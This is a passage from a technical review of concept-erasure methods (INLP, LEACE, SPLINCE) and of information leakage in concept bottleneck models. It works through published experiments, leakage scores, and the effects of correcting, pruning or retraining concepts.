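| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Length of the sentence |

They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. They started from *clean* classifiers, trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Such a classifier has no reason to use the concept, so correctly deleting the concept should not affect it.

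INLP damaged the clean classifiers on all four datasets. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every level except zero correlation. On the two Twitter datasets, it ended below 60%. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier frozen in these tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrained its last layer. Freezing probably exaggerates the loss, because a retrained layer could use whatever task information remains.

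Stopping early to avoid this damage can leave the classifier worse than before. In the synthetic text, the researchers could change a sentence's length directly and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length moved the prediction by about 25%, more than it had with the original classifier. As the theorem predicts, deletion had mixed sentence length into the classifier's input features, even though the classifier's weights had not changed.

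The same experiments undermine amnesic probing, a use of INLP in which Elazar and colleagues treated a drop in BERT's accuracy after deleting a concept as evidence that BERT had been using it. Kumar and colleagues saw such drops in classifiers that had never used the concept. Elazar and colleagues also compared their results with deleting random directions, but this doesn't remove the problem, because random directions are not correlated with the task in the way that a probe's directions are. A drop in accuracy is therefore harder to interpret than no change, and the large drop they found after deleting parts of speech may overstate how much BERT relied on them.

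Researchers usually can't edit a concept such as the race of a tweet's author directly in the text. For those cases, Kumar and colleagues proposed a *spuriousness score*. It uses the minority groups, which are the examples where the usual correlation fails, such as female surgeons and male nurses. A classifier that relies on gender will do badly on them. The score compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier:

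> spuriousness = |1 − (minority accuracy of the classifier) / (minority accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If a clean classifier is right on about 80% of the minority examples and the tested one on about 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct measurement. But it can be misleading after a destructive edit. In the same example, a classifier that guesses at random would score 0.375 because its minority accuracy is 50%, even though it uses no concept. The score is therefore best read together with overall accuracy.

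Adversarial training did little better than INLP by this measure. On MultiNLI it lowered the score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the other three datasets it did not significantly reduce the score, and on the synthetic text it raised the score from zero. When Kumar and colleagues started adversarial training from a clean classifier, the classifier began to use the concept. None of this would have been visible in the adversary's accuracy, which stopped falling at about the level that the task label alone would allow, just as it would have if the deletion had worked perfectly.

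### What later methods changed

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that every method built on a probe would fail in similar ways. Several later methods either don't use a probe's weights as the direction to delete or don't delete whole dimensions.

INLP's weakness is that the direction a classifier uses may not be the one an edit should remove. Ravfogel explained on LessWrong that RLACE, the linear method from 2022, began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal. The attempt failed for classification, and RLACE disturbs representations less than INLP because it removes a single direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) showed that a single projection, which removes the difference between the groups' means, protects word embeddings against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. LEACE uses the same difference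 in means but adds whitening.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, recommend using mean projection or LEACE instead of INLP for amnesic probing, because INLP makes random changes to the representation in addition to the intended one. Among nonlinear methods, *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the shrinking that Kumar and colleagues described by moving each representation towards the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe, which does not remove a dimension in every round.

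These changes limit how much the representation is altered overall, but none explicitly protects the task, so the task still suffers if it needs the small part they alter. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, addressed this by estimating the directions of the task and the unwanted concept together, then removing only the unwanted concept's directions.

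### SPLINCE

A more exact answer is SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, originally called SPLICE. Among all linear edits, it finds the one that changes representations least, on average, while satisfying two constraints:

- **Erasure.** The edited representation has zero covariance with the concept, as with LEACE.
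- **Preservation.** Its covariance with the task label is the same as before the edit.

For a concept and a task that each have two values, SPLINCE can be written in nearly the same form as LEACE. Let δ be the difference between the mean representations of the concept's two groups, γ the same difference for the two task classes, and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations. Then

> r(x) = x − [v·(x − E[X]) / (v·δ)] δ, with v = Σ⁻¹(δ − κγ),

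where κ is the number that makes v·γ zero. LEACE is the case κ = 0. Both methods subtract a multiple of δ, but SPLINCE decides how much to subtract with a score, v·x, that is uncorrelated with the task label. Subtracting it therefore leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. With more than two classes, the same idea applies to whole subspaces. After whitening, SPLINCE deletes the directions that covary with the concept and holds fixed those that covary with the task.

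In the four-value example, δ points along (0.8, 1) and γ along (1, 0.8), which gives κ = 0.8 and v = (−0.8, 1). The edit turns (y, z) into

> r(x) = (y, z) − [(z − 0.8y) / 0.36] (0.8, 1) = [(y − 0.8z) / 0.36] (1, 0.8).

LEACE returned (y − 0.8z, 0). Both results contain y − 0.8z, but at different scales. The covariance of y − 0.8z with y is 0.36, so dividing by 0.36 restores the original covariance of 1. Multiplying by (1, 0.8) then gives the second entry its original covariance of 0.8 with y.

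This restoration enlarges the values. SPLINCE changes the first entry from ±1 to ±0.56 in the 90% of cases where y and z agree, and to ±5 in the rest. The mean squared change to the representation is 4.56, compared with 1.64 for LEACE. SPLINCE also hides the concept no better than LEACE, since a cubic probe can still recover z exactly from y − 0.8z.

### When the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters

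If someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited representations without regularisation, SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions. *Regularisation* is a penalty on large weights. The reason is that both edits remove only multiples of δ. Applying LEACE to the output of SPLINCE therefore gives the same result as applying LEACE to the original, and the reverse is also true:

> LEACE(SPLINCE(x)) = LEACE(x) and SPLINCE(LEACE(x)) = SPLINCE(x)

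Each edited representation is therefore a linear function of the other. A linear classifier trained on either one can match any classifier trained on the other by adjusting its weights, so the best predictions are the same for both. Preserving the covariance with the task doesn't help a linear classifier recover anything that LEACE removed. The same argument applies to linear probes for the concept, including probes within a single task class.

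Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights. In the four-value example, a classifier needs weights about 3.6 times as large on LEACE's output as on SPLINCE's to make the same predictions, so the penalty will weaken the task signal more after LEACE.

The difference between LEACE and SPLINCE is greatest when nobody retrains the later layers, as when someone edits a language model in the middle and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, suppose a frozen classifier predicts y = +1 whenever the first entry exceeds 0.5, and is always right before the edit. LEACE reduces the entry to 0.2 in most of the positive cases, so the classifier misses them and its accuracy falls to 55%. SPLINCE leaves those cases at 0.56, just above the threshold, so the classifier remains perfect. With a threshold of 0.6, it would miss them after SPLINCE too, because preserving a covariance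 does not preserve each value.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than earlier methods did, both on Bias in Bios and on WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether models resolve pronouns by occupational stereotypes. They also edited three Llama language models, where it is difficult to separate stereotypes about an occupation from the gender that is part of the meaning of a word like "waitress". Given the equivalence, any advantage for a retrained linear classifier must come from regularisation, while frozen language models can benefit directly.

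SPLINCE also protects only the labelled task covered by its second constraint. It can damage information about other properties of the text more than LEACE does, because it changes the representations more overall. LEACE is safer for someone who shares edited representations for unknown purposes and so has no task labels to use.

### When the task and the concept coincide

SPLINCE works only if the task and the concept covary with the representation in different directions. If y and z are always equal, δ and γ are the same covariance. The two constraints then contradict each other, because the edit would have to reduce that covariance to zero and also leave it unchanged.

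Problems begin well before that point. If ρ is the correlation between y and z in the four-value example, SPLINCE's first entry is ±1/(1 + ρ) when they agree and ±1/(1 − ρ) when they differ. The larger value is 5 at 90% agreement (ρ = 0.8) and 50 at 99% agreement (ρ = 0.98). The edit also depends increasingly on the few examples where y and z differ. Among 10,000 biographies with 99% agreement, only about 100 would help distinguish the concept from the task, and a few unusual ones could change the result considerably.

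When the concept and the task label always agree, no method can remove one from a representation and keep the other, because anything that predicts the label predicts the concept equally well. This holds for linear and nonlinear edits, bottleneck models, and any other design.

The only remedy is additional information about how the two concepts differ. If every surgeon in a dataset is male, biographies of female surgeons would provide it. Kumar and colleagues suggest creating such examples by rewriting a text so that only the concept changes, then training the model to represent both versions alike. This avoids deleting task features, provided the rewritten pairs are good and varied enough to cover the many ways a text can express the concept. When the aim is fair decisions, they suggest constraining the model's predictions instead, where one can state precisely what fairness requires.

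## Do the concepts in a bottleneck model carry more than their labels say?

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer decides in advance which number stands for which concept. To try to delete "bone spurs" from the arthritis model, a user overwrites one entry in a list, without having to search for a direction. This removes the information only if no other entry contains information about bone spurs, and it removes nothing else only if the overwritten entry contains nothing else. Training ensures neither condition, because the labels determine what each entry should predict but don't limit what else it may contain.

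### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train a bottleneck model's concept predictor g, which outputs the concept values ĉ = g(x), and its *head* f, which computes the answer from them:

- **Independent.** The concept predictor learns to match the concept labels c, and the head separately learns to predict the answer y from the true labels.
- **Sequential.** The concept predictor learns in the same way, but the head then learns from its predictions instead of the true labels.
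- **Joint.** Both parts learn together by minimizing λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y), where L_c penalizes wrong concepts and L_y penalizes wrong answers.

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts in training. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary neural network. Only joint training optimizes the concept predictor to help the head, but in sequential training the head can still use any information the predictions contain.

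A concept value can be *hard* (0 or 1), *soft* (a probability), or a *logit* (the unbounded number from which a network computes a probability).

### How a probability can carry a second message

Suppose that 95% of a group of knee x-rays show bone spurs and that half of the group come from patients with severe arthritis, whether or not spurs are present. The best soft value for "bone spurs" is 0.95 for every x-ray. A jointly trained model could instead output 0.97 for the severe cases and 0.93 for the others. A reader would conclude from either value that spurs are very likely. But a head that computes 100 × (ĉ − 0.95) from the concept value ĉ gets logits of +2 for the severe cases and −2 for the others, which correspond to 88% and 12% probabilities of severe arthritis.

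Adding this second message raises the average concept loss only from 0.199 to 0.203, while the loss on the answer falls from 0.693 to 0.127, so adding it lowers the joint training loss unless λ is above about 120. The message is even easier to read from logits, because the two values become 3.48 and 2.59, which a much smaller weight can separate.

Independent training mostly prevents this, because nothing in training on only 0s and 1s pushes the head to give one concept a weight of 100. Rounding the values prevents it altogether in this example, since both become 1. But rounding also discards useful information. If a blurred x-ray makes spurs only 60% likely, the head should rely on them less, which it can't do once 0.6 is rounded up to 1.

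### The first reports

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. For each of the ten concepts, they trained an arthritis model with only that concept and compared it with a head that received the concept's true label. If the concept value carried no other information, the model should not have beaten that head. The table shows the error in the predicted severity grade.

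| Training | One concept, average of ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true labels | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so a single number carried most of the model's information about a knee. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same λ as Koh and colleagues, 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

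They concluded that sequential and independent models perform about as well as the head with true labels. But the sequential models had lower error than that head on nine of the ten concepts and matched it on the tenth. A noisy copy of a label can't predict the answer better than the label itself, so the sequential models' concept values must have contained information beyond the labels. In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues reported in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones.

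### Two scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined two scores that compare learned concept values with the true labels. *Concepts-task leakage* (CTL) is the extra information that a learned value carries about the answer:

> CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

Dividing by H(y), the average number of bits needed to state the answer, keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Interconcept leakage* (ICL) is the extra information that two learned values carry about each other:

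> ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and over its pairs of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues illustrated leakage with a synthetic task, y = c₁ OR c₂, where the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. In a hard model, the predictions for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, apart from some uncertain cases. In a soft model with λ = 1, these predictions also varied with the second concept and with the answer, although rounding them gave essentially the same concept accuracy. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

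An invented case shows how the scores work on this task. Suppose the two concepts are independent and each is present half of the time. The answer is then yes in three quarters of cases, so H(y) is 0.811 bits, of which the first concept provides 0.311. Now let ĉ₁ be 0.9 if the first concept is present, 0.4 if only the second is, and 0.1 if neither is. Rounding ĉ₁ always gives the right label for the first concept, but the unrounded value determines the answer, so its CTL is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.62. When the first concept is absent, the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 also reveals whether the second is present. The ICL between ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ is therefore 0.41, even if ĉ₂ is hard and always correct. The same signal raises both scores, so they should not be added as if they measured separate leaks.

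To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues gave each trained head the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell short of a head trained on true concepts from the start. This loss may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, two soft models predicted every concept and answer correctly. When given the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

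Across six synthetic datasets and two real ones (birds and skin lesions), CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and ICL's from 0.41 to 0.86. The correlation for an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept's label from another concept's value, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL's correlation was weakest on skin lesions, where it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the loss. A high CTL score on that dataset is a reason to check the model, but it doesn't precisely predict how the model will behave.

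The formulas can also miss leaked information that is split between two values, because they measure values only singly or in pairs. Suppose one value records a yes-or-no property of the image that is unrelated to the answer, and another records the same property but reversed whenever the answer is yes. If yes and no are equally common for both the property and the answer, neither value predicts the answer or the other value, but together they determine the answer exactly. The formulas can also miss a leak when the concept predictor is poor, because the information it has lost about the concept offsets the leaked information in the subtraction.

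### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to identify four causes of leakage. The first is a low λ. Raising λ reduced leakage in bottleneck models that use probabilities and in those that use logits, but never to zero. Training often failed when λ was roughly 10 or higher. On one synthetic task, only three of five runs at each such setting exceeded 90% accuracy on the answer. On the 3D shapes, leakage rose again at these high values.

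Leakage also occurs when a concept value can hold more information than its label needs. A yes-or-no label needs only one bit, but a logit can be any real number. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities, even at their best λ.

Missing concepts also tend to increase leakage, because the model can lower its loss by encoding the missing information in the values of the remaining concepts. The researchers kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts, which reduced the accuracy of a head given the true concept labels from 100% to 83.6%. They removed concepts from the other datasets too, and leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

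The last cause is a head that is too simple for the task. If the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, no linear head can compute it from the true labels, but the concept predictor can compute it and put the result into a concept value. Giving linear heads nonlinear tasks increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. However, one of the three tasks is a doubtful example. As the paper defines it, the answer is yes when the third concept and at least one of the other two are present. A linear head can compute that, so something else must explain why the paper's linear head reached only 68.7% on the true labels.

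*Concept embedding models* leave far more room for extra information in each concept value. They represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass the head a mixture weighted by the concept's predicted probability. Training compares only the probability with the concept's label, so the vectors can contain any other information that helps the head predict. These models stayed about as accurate when up to 90% of the bird concepts were removed. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors also contained more information about other concepts as λ increased, the opposite of what happened in ordinary bottleneck models.

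A further effect, *alignment leakage*, appeared in two of five datasets. Training replaces some predicted probabilities with true labels, which selects the vector that matches the label. The model can learn to put more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other. Selecting the matching vector then improves the answer for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

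### A penalty on everything except the concept

The usual training objective requires each concept value to predict its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this imposes no bottleneck, since a value that encoded the entire image would satisfy it. They also require that a value z contain no information about the image X beyond its concept c, which is written I(z;X | c) = 0.

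Their *minimal concept bottleneck model* approximates this with a penalty. Each value has a target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the training loss includes γ times the squared distance from the target. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise makes small deviations from the target hard for the head to read, and the penalty discourages large ones.

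To measure leakage, two classifiers were trained to predict an unlabelled property of the image, one from the true concept labels alone and the other from those labels and the bottleneck model's concept values. The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the model's values remove. In the MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets, which contain images of simple objects, the task was to identify an object's shape. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

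| Model | MPI3D, leakage | Accuracy | Shapes3D, leakage | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100% | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

All the bottleneck models predicted the concepts perfectly on MPI3D and Shapes3D. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the object's shape fell to 25% and 30%, which suggests that the labelled concepts contain little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy therefore came mostly from leakage.

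The low-γ model on Shapes3D shows a weakness of their score. Its measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet it still identified every shape. The score tests for floor and wall colour, but the values were evidently leaking the shape itself. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed hardly any of the unlabelled information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult on more varied images.

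The vertical position in MPI3D was irrelevant to the task, but the ordinary bottleneck's values still removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about it. Leakage can therefore occur even when training doesn't reward it, because nothing in the training removes the information.

### Can a hard value leak?

Rounding concept predictions seems simpler than adding a penalty, but researchers disagree about whether it stops leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that a hard model, which uses rounded predictions, cannot leak by definition if its two parts are trained independently. Almudévar and colleagues found no systematic advantage for hard models or for autoregressive ones, which predict yes-or-no concepts one after another. On MPI3D, an autoregressive model had a leakage score of 28.2%, about the same as the ordinary bottleneck model.

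Much of this disagreement comes from where the studies measured. Almudévar and colleagues examined the values before they were turned into yes-or-no answers. The autoregressive model identified only 24.2% of the shapes, so the information was in the network but did not reach the head.

However, "by definition" is too strong, even by Parisini and colleagues' own formula. Suppose a concept and the answer are each present half of the time and agree in 90% of cases, and the image shows the answer clearly but not the concept. The most accurate concept predictor will then output the answer, which matches the concept label 90% of the time. The true label provides 0.53 bits about the answer, but the rounded prediction provides 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.47 even though the predictor was not trained on the answer labels.

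The hard models that Parisini and colleagues tested scored close to zero, presumably because their predictors recognised the concepts well. The arthritis models of Margeloiu and colleagues may leak more. For six of the ten concepts, the independently trained head had a slightly lower error with the predicted value than with the true label. The predicted values were not rounded, so this result is only suggestive for hard models.

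### Newer measurements

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark, compared architectures on pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type. The concept list was realistically incomplete. It covered six of ten foot shapes, so robots with the other four had every foot concept marked absent. The table gives the two leakage scores from one training run of each model.

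| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the image, so it can do this without encoding extra information in its concept values. Its low scores therefore do not show that it leaks the least.

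The concept embedding model preserved information about feet missing from its concept list. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on robots with unlisted feet, using the vectors for the six foot concepts, all of which should have meant "absent". The probe distinguished pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with listed feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on robots with unlisted feet, depending on the run. The model's own prediction head also made little use of the information, because it had learned only from listed feet.

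In another test, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded some of each model's concept predictions to yes or no. On the robots affected, accuracy fell by about 18 points for the concept embedding and probabilistic models and by 6 for the energy-based model. The ordinary bottleneck lost no accuracy, so any extra information in its concept predictions had no effect on its answers. They interpret a loss from rounding as leakage when it is about as large as the loss from supplying the correct concept values. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about a concept, so the size of the loss does not measure leakage alone.

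The *label-free* bottleneck model has shown some of the strongest leakage. It needs no human annotation, because a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, scores each image on them. The head receives these continuous scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) tested this model by shuffling the concept labels across the training images, so that each image kept its own class but received another image's whole set of concept labels. The labels remained correlated with one another but no longer described the image. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

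Park ran the test on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts.

| Model, trained on shuffled concept labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 1% |
| Hard bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Park's latent class model | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3% |

The label-free model was 64.8% accurate with the true concept scores, so shuffling made no real difference. Its head can recognise the classes from 892 continuous numbers whatever their names are, so it does not need meaningful concepts. However, Park had to switch off a filter in the standard label-free method that would have rejected every shuffled concept.

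The stochastic model draws yes-or-no concept values from a distribution that includes their correlations. Its leak is small, at 5.0%, but it suggests that yes-or-no values can leak information when the concept predictor also learns from the answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the same jointly trained architecture could pass at one value of λ and fail at another.

### Why correlated concepts look like leakage

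Park's latent class model deliberately lets concepts predict one another. It sorts images into groups with similar combinations of concepts, so evidence for one concept raises the probability of others in the same group. In Park's example with faces, three of four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one of four without earrings, because both items are part of dressing up.

Now suppose that a scarf hides everyone's neck. A good necklace predictor should output 0.75 for people with earrings and 0.25 for the rest. These probabilities are correct, but they also reveal exactly who is wearing earrings. If half of the people wear them, the true necklace and earrings labels share 0.19 bits of information, while the predicted necklace value and a correct earrings value share one bit. The ICL is therefore 0.81, as high as it would be if the necklace value were a code for earrings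 instead of a correct probability. In either case, a user who deletes the earrings concept leaves the same information in the necklace value.

Parisini and colleagues subtract the correlation between the true labels, but this separates leakage from legitimate prediction only when the model can detect each concept clearly. Their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, also became less informative when they made the concepts more correlated. On the three synthetic datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost when the model was given true concepts fell from 0.75 to 0.54, from 0.83 to 0.67 and from 0.84 to 0.79. The correlation for ICL also fell on all three.

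In the bird dataset, comparing a model's concepts with the labels can fail completely. Koh and colleagues gave every training image of a species the same concept labels, whether or not the photograph shows the feature. A network can therefore recognise the species from its overall appearance and output that species' leg colour without looking at the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this when they mapped which pixels influenced each concept. In both independently and jointly trained models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" did not pick out the legs. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit bottleneck models. But if the network does infer concepts from the species, both leakage scores can be zero, because its predictions match the labels perfectly.

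## What happens when a concept in a bottleneck model is corrected or deleted?

People overwrite a concept's value in a bottleneck model either to give the model information about the concept or to take that information away. A radiologist who sees that the arthritis model has missed a bone spur can make a *correction* by setting "bone spurs" to "present" for that x-ray and letting the model recompute its answer. A hospital that doesn't want the model to use bone spurs at all needs a *deletion*, which sets the concept to the same value for every x-ray.

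Correcting a concept and deleting it can change the same number, but success at one does not show that the other will work. A hidden copy of the concept elsewhere in the model affects the two edits differently. A corrected value can outweigh the copy, whereas a deletion leaves the copy as the only source of information about the concept.

### How the edits work in three designs

In a plain bottleneck model with a linear head, the score for an answer is w₁ĉ₁ + … + wₖĉₖ + b, where each ĉ is a predicted concept value. Correcting a concept replaces its ĉᵢ with the true value for one input, while deleting it sets its weight wᵢ to zero for every input. After deletion, the concept can affect the answer only through the values of the other concepts.

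Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced to make bottlenecks more accurate, mix a "present" vector cᵢ⁺ and an "absent" vector cᵢ⁻ for each concept:

> ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢcᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)cᵢ⁻

Here p̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A correction sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The network computes both vectors from the image, so the selected one still varies between images. Fixing p̂ᵢ at 0 for every image would not reliably delete the concept, because the "absent" vector could differ between x-rays with and without bone spurs. Deleting the concept from this part of the model requires replacing the whole vector with a constant.

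Other models add a *side channel*, a path from the input to the answer that carries no concept labels. Correcting or deleting a concept does not change this channel, which may consist of extra units beside the labelled ones or a separate score added at the end.

| Design | Correction | Deletion | What still varies with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | Insert the true value | Set the weight to zero | Values of the other concepts |
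| Concept embedding | Select the "present" or "absent" vector | Replace the vector with a constant | The other vectors and, after a correction, the selected one |
| Side channel | Insert the true value | Set the weight to zero | Values of the other concepts and the whole side channel |

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, warn that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries a lot of information about the answer. They measure reliance on the side channel by replacing its contents with something that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the model's answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where the labelled concepts were sufficient. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between answers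 given with the original and replaced contents raised the score.

A high score doesn't show that the side channel is free of a particular concept. But if removing the side channel never changes the answers, a user can drop it before deleting any concepts and work with a plain bottleneck model. At the other extreme, the head may not use the concepts at all. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that correcting concepts then has no effect, and the same must be true of deleting them. So a deletion that leaves every answer unchanged may mean that the model was getting its information from somewhere else.

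### Pruning a concept from a finished model

Koh and colleagues showed how to correct a bottleneck model one input at a time. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) wanted edits that change the model's behaviour on all inputs. They started from a trained image network and, for each concept, fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations of 50 pairs of example images. The classifier gives the concept's direction, cᵢ. An image with representation x has the concept value x·cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖², and a sparse linear head predicts the answer from these values.

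They tested deletion on ten artificial shifts between training and test photographs. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. The model could therefore learn to treat dogs as evidence of tables. The researchers knew which concept was misleading in each case and tried two edits:

- **Prune.** Set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table".
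- **Prune and normalize.** Also enlarge the remaining positive weights for "table" until their sum is what it was before.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on images from the test setting. They also repeated everything on a *residual variant*, which adds a second linear predictor that takes the network's whole representation as input. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Before | Prune | Prune and normalize | Fine-tune |
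|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Residual variant | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

The plain model's best edit recovered almost half of the gain from fine-tuning without using any new images. But about two thirds of that improvement came from normalization, which enlarges the remaining weights and deletes nothing. This is probably because a test photograph of a table contains no dog, so the dog value may already add little to its score. Pruning then can't replace the points that tables used to get from dogs, but enlarging the other weights can. If the weights were 2 for "dog" and 1 each for "wood" and "legs", normalization after pruning "dog" would raise "wood" and "legs" to 2 each.

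The edit was also narrower than deleting the concept. It removed the dog concept's weight for the table class, but the concept could still affect the scores of other classes and so change the model's prediction.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the residual variant gained less because information about the misleading concept may have remained in the residual. The algebra shows how this could happen. The full score for a class is

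> w₁(x·c₁)/‖c₁‖² + … + wₖ(x·cₖ)/‖cₖ‖² + v·x + b,

where v holds the residual predictor's weights. Pruning "dog" removes one term from the sum but leaves v·x. If v has any component along the dog direction, the score still responds to dogs. The plain model has a milder version of the same problem, because concept directions overlap. If "dog" and "paw" have directions of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, moving a representation one unit towards "dog" raises its "paw" value by 0.5, whatever the weight on "dog".

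The order of the steps matters too. The researchers fitted the residual before the deletion, when the bottleneck already used the dog concept, so the residual was less likely to learn it. Refitting the residual on the same photographs after pruning could teach it the information that the deletion had removed.

Their second experiment gave a different result for the residual variant. Thirty volunteers with machine learning experience each edited models for nine such shifts. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune, without knowing the model's accuracy. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9% for the plain model and from 64.2% to 73.6% for the residual variant. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly in both.

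The residual variant lagged well behind in the first experiment and hardly at all in the second. The second experiment used concepts taken from text descriptions, which may have covered more of the task and left less for the residual to learn. Neither experiment tested whether the residual still encoded the dog, since both measured only accuracy on new images.

### Removing concepts and retraining

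In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) expected removal alone to fail in two ways. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it performs badly without them.

The study tested this on two image tasks. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the birds were pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind had the matching background, water or land. The second was to tell cats from dogs, where the misleading cue was an indoor or outdoor setting. One model was a post-hoc bottleneck with concepts described in words, and the other was PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical image patches. Six computer science students reviewed the concepts that each trained model used and marked those that seemed irrelevant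 to the animal.

The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of animal and background. A model that relies on the background scores poorly because it fails on waterbirds over land.

| Edit | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc, birds | Post-hoc, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Remove marked concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
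| Remove, then retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Remove, then retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

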